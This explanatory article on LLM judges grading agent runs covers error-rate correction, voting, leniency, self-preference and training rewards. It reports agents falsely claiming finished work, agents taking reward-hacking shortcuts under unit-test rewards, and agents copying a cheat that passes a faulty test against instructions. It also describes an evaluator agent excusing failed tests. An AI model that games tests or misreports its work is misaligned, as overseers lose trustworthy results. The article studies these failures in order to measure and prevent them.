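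Labels from unit tests have errors too, as the benchmark audits showed. Li had three judges assess coding agents' patches and then gave a sample of the patches to another model, GPT-5.5, along with the issue, the human fix and the tests, but not the test results or the judges' verdicts. GPT-5.5 disagreed with about 3% of the test labels where all the judges had agreed with them. It disagreed with 23% where most judges had accepted a patch that failed the tests, and with 49% where most had rejected a patch that passed. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the tests, although GPT-5.5 may also make the same mistakes as the judges.

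Annotators should normally see the same evidence as the evaluator, as they did in MM-ToolSandBox, so that a disagreement reflects poor reasoning and not a missing record. A smaller set of labels from people with full access to the environment would show how much the evaluator and the annotators both miss because their evidence is incomplete.

The evaluator and the labels also need to use the same standard. Li tested judges on τ-bench, whose score depends only on the final database. The benchmark's written policy also forbids agents to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The prompt asked the judges whether the agent had followed the policy, and GPT-6 Sol often cited this rule when it rejected Claude's successful conversations. On the retail tasks, Claude did 9.0 percentage points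 better than GPT-4o according to the database, but 17.8 points worse according to GPT-6 Sol. Part of the judge's apparent error came from enforcing a rule that the benchmark's score doesn't measure.

### Correcting a success rate

Even a fairly accurate evaluator distorts an agent's success rate. Let r be the share of good results that it accepts, s the share of bad results that it rejects, and t the true success rate. The evaluator passes some good results and some bad ones:

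```
observed rate = r × t + (1 − s) × (1 − t)
```

Solving for t gives the correction:

```
t = (observed rate + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)
```

Suppose r is 0.9, s is 0.8, and the evaluator passes 50% of an agent's runs:

```
t = (0.5 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 43%
```

Out of 1,000 runs, about 429 were good, and the evaluator accepted 386 of them. It also accepted 114 of the 571 bad runs, so it accepted 500 runs in total.

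Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take this correction from a 1978 paper on imperfect screening tests. They point out that the distortion can go either way. With the same evaluator:

| True success rate | Observed success rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 43% | 50% |
| 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 83% |

The evaluator overrates weak agents and underrates strong ones. The gap it measures between any two agents is 70% of the true gap, because r + s − 1 is 0.7.

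The corrected rate is less certain than it looks because r and s are estimates too. If the developer estimated them from 100 good and 100 bad labeled runs, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval of about 34% to 51% for the corrected rate of 43%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 200 labeled runs rather than the 1,000 judged ones. The bad runs contribute about three times as much of it as the good ones here, so labeling more bad runs would reduce it most. Lee and colleagues suggest first labeling a few runs of each kind, such as ten, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between good and bad runs.

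### When the correction fails

If r + s is close to 1, the evaluator is close to guessing, and the formula divides by a number near zero. With r and s both at 0.55, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes ten points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying the correction indiscriminately for this reason. The corrected rate can also be impossible. For the evaluator in the earlier example, an observed rate of 15% would be corrected to −7%.

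A more common problem is that r and s differ between agents. The correction still works if a new agent succeeds more or less often, as long as the evaluator makes mistakes at the same rates as before. Suppose the new agent's failures are more convincing, so the evaluator rejects only 60% of them instead of 80%. If the evaluator passes 50% of the new agent's runs, the true success rate is 20%, but a developer who uses the old value of s will report 43%.

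Li found that error rates do vary this much. The three judges saw the issue and the patch from 35 versions of coding agents on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Test results served as the reference:

| Judge | Failed patches accepted, median agent | Lowest and highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% and 95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% and 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% and 69.0% |

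The judges accepted more of the failed patches from stronger agents, even when Li compared failures on the same tasks. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and how often the judges accepted its failed patches averaged 0.82. It was 0.94 in a later test with eight versions of another agent program. These comparisons used existing agents, so they don't show that making an agent stronger causes judges to accept more of its failed patches. Errors in the tests could also contribute, but GPT-5.5 didn't dispute the labels more often for stronger agents.

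Li then took 20 pairs of older and newer versions, estimated each judge's r and s on the older version, and used those estimates to correct the newer version's score. The correction made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases. The average error in the difference between the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

Uncorrected scores can also mislead. In one comparison, a later setup that used high reasoning effort scored 0.4 points lower on the tests than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is not a detectable change. Two of the judges scored it 8.0 and 9.6 points higher.

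*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting a score only when the labeled runs cover the kind of runs being judged, and otherwise reporting a range. It also recommends checking a random sample of current runs, though its procedure hasn't yet been tested with live judges. In Li's simulations, such checks gave reliable comparisons, but adding the judge's verdicts to the labels helped little. With 80 labeled tasks, it narrowed the interval by only about 5%.

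### What repeated runs and voting can fix

Suppose an evaluator is wrong on 20% of runs. If its mistakes are random, so that each new verdict is a fresh draw, a majority vote over three verdicts is wrong about half as often:

```
3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 0.10
```

If it makes the same mistakes every time, the vote is still wrong on 20%.

Real evaluators are closer to the second case. When Li gave the same judges the same patches again, the judges repeated their earlier verdicts 88% to 92% of the time, but they accepted a large share of failed patches. Im cites a large study in which judges' agreement with their own earlier verdicts exceeded 0.95, even though the judges were systematically biased.

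Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli had nine models from seven developers answer the language questions, and estimated how many independent votes they were worth:

```
independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)
                  = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2
```

Here k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the majority vote was right on 72.0% and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other sets, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but the developer would need labels to know which model is best. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, their answer was wrong about 9% of the time.

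These were short language questions, many of them ambiguous, so the figure of 2.2 may not hold for agent runs. But the pattern also appears in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), where language models that scored answers against rubrics agreed with each other more than with the labels. Setting them to high reasoning effort changed their accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

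Voting can work when judges have opposite biases. On τ-bench, GPT-6 Sol favored GPT-4o and the other three judges favored Claude. When Li required three of the four judges to accept a conversation, the error in comparing the two agents fell to 2.7 points on airline tasks and 0.5 on retail tasks. On the coding patches, where the judges' errors were more similar, a majority vote had an average error of 4.3 points, slightly worse than the single judges' average of 3.8. Voting also can't reveal a fault that is missing from the packet.

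### Leniency and family preference

Judges of computer-using agents tend to be too generous. In *OSReward* (2026), wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, or about two to one for the strongest judges. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task.

Judges can be similarly generous when they evaluate code. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that they give too much credit for clear names, neat structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the program runs. One judge gave a codebase 4 out of 5, while a human expert gave it 2. Judges can also be too strict about trivial things. One failed an agent for not pointing out stray punctuation, which the expert considered far less important than the three-year commercial commitment at stake.

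The direction of the bias therefore has to be measured for each judge and task. GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the median coding agent's failed patches, but on τ-bench it rejected 79% of the successful conversations.

Some judges also favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, this bias averaged 1.22 ranking positions with a rubric and 1.26 without one, so the rubric barely helped.

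Preference for other models from the same developer is harder to measure, because those models may have given better answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes how researchers separate this preference from real differences in quality, for example by using tasks whose answers they can check. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most judges overrated models from their own family. On its measure, where 1 means no preference, GPT-5 scored 11.91 on coding problems. But two Llama judges scored below 0.8 on health questions, which means they rated models from their own family more harshly than others.

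The evidence that judges favor their own model family is weaker for agent runs. Li made 14 same-family comparisons with the AgentRewardBench data and found a clear difference in only three. One Claude judge accepted Claude's failed runs 5.7 percentage points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, while a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often.

### Believing a claim of success

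*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied runs in which an agent claimed to have finished but the database showed that it had not. These false successes made up 45% of all failures in simulated airline service and 48% in simulated retail service. They made up only 3% in a telecom setting, where the simulated customer could check the result, though other differences between the settings may also have contributed.

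Advani gave five judges the trajectories with several kinds of instructions and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a random false success more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it didn't see the agent's closing message. With that message, it scored 0.58. It scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's full description of the correct result, so more information about the task didn't solve the problem. The judges treated confident language as evidence that the work was done.

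A simple program based on which words appear did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If people could review only 10% of runs, the program would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Advani had identified false successes partly by the wording of the closing message, which could favor such a program, but the program did nearly as well when trained on the rest of the text. Half of its flags were false alarms, and it lost much of its accuracy when moved between airline and retail tasks. The program can help choose runs for review, but it can't replace checking the database.

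An agent's closing message doesn't always mislead judges. Li randomly added the agent's final message to the packet for some of the coding patches, and this had no detectable effect on how often the three judges accepted failed patches. The results rule out an average increase of more than about 1 to 3.5 percentage points. This may be because the packet also contained the patch itself, which the judges could assess more directly than the agent's claim.

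People or agents may also try to mislead an evaluator deliberately, and error rates measured on ordinary runs don't cover that case.

### When verdicts become training rewards

A false acceptance distorts an agent's score, and if a developer uses the verdicts for training, it also makes the agent more likely to repeat the bad result. If the evaluator consistently accepts one kind of bad result, the agent will tend to produce more of it. Random mistakes are less harmful because they partly cancel out over many runs.

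Cognition wrote in 2024 that, for most tasks, criticizing a solution is much easier than producing one. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that this is reversing for coding agents, because they can now write complex solutions that are hard to check.

In its first experiment, the Qwen Team trained an agent on coding tasks, with unit tests as the reward. Some runs passed by a shortcut, such as finding the published fix. In an earlier sample, runs that retrieved solution material passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so they earned the reward more often. The team added a monitor that examined each run's commands, network use and edits, and lowered the reward for suspicious behavior. During training, a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list.

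These are the averages on three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the other two:

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The agent trained without the monitor had better test results but solved far fewer tasks honestly. The monitor also supplied the flags for this table, so any shortcut it missed would count as an honest pass.

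In the second experiment, which was about web pages, the judge at first saw only code and fixed screenshots, and the agent learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that also used recordings of the page in operation. To make the recordings, a model planned clicks and other actions, and a program carried them out in a browser. With this judge as the reward, code length stayed stable and the agent scored higher on test tasks.

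For whole programs written from a specification, the team used an evaluator agent. It often read the code without running it, and sometimes it repaired the program before grading it or excused failed tests. Over several revisions of its instructions, the share of tasks on which it picked the best of up to four programs rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A still more detailed version of the instructions lowered this to 59.6%.

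A model trained on runs that the evaluator had approved scored 23.5 on a test of this kind of work, modestly better than the 21.6 scored by a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen runs. A model trained on all the runs, about twice as many, scored 24.8.

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as an agent improves, and that developers have to keep updating the evaluator. Li's finding that judges accept more failures from stronger agents supports this. A developer who trains against an evaluator should also keep some labeled tasks out of training and label the new agent's runs on them, because the evaluator's old error rates may no longer apply.

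### Cheats that spread between agents

A false acceptance can change agents' behavior without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems. Each problem in the main experiments had one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass that test, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

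When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a cheating submission that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat reduced cheating by later agents but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw these cheats in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", and 59 of 172 still cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents copy an accepted cheat because the label "accepted" works as permission and because the record shows a method that passes when every honest solution fails. A rejection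 removes the permission, but the next agent can still see the method.

The effect carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on 70% of second problems, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents that had never seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was much smaller (39% and 32%).

Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when it was labeled "accepted".

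The experiments don't show how often such cheating starts or spreads in real use, because most of them used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and most began with a cheat that Vaid planted. Results also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid hasn't tested that.
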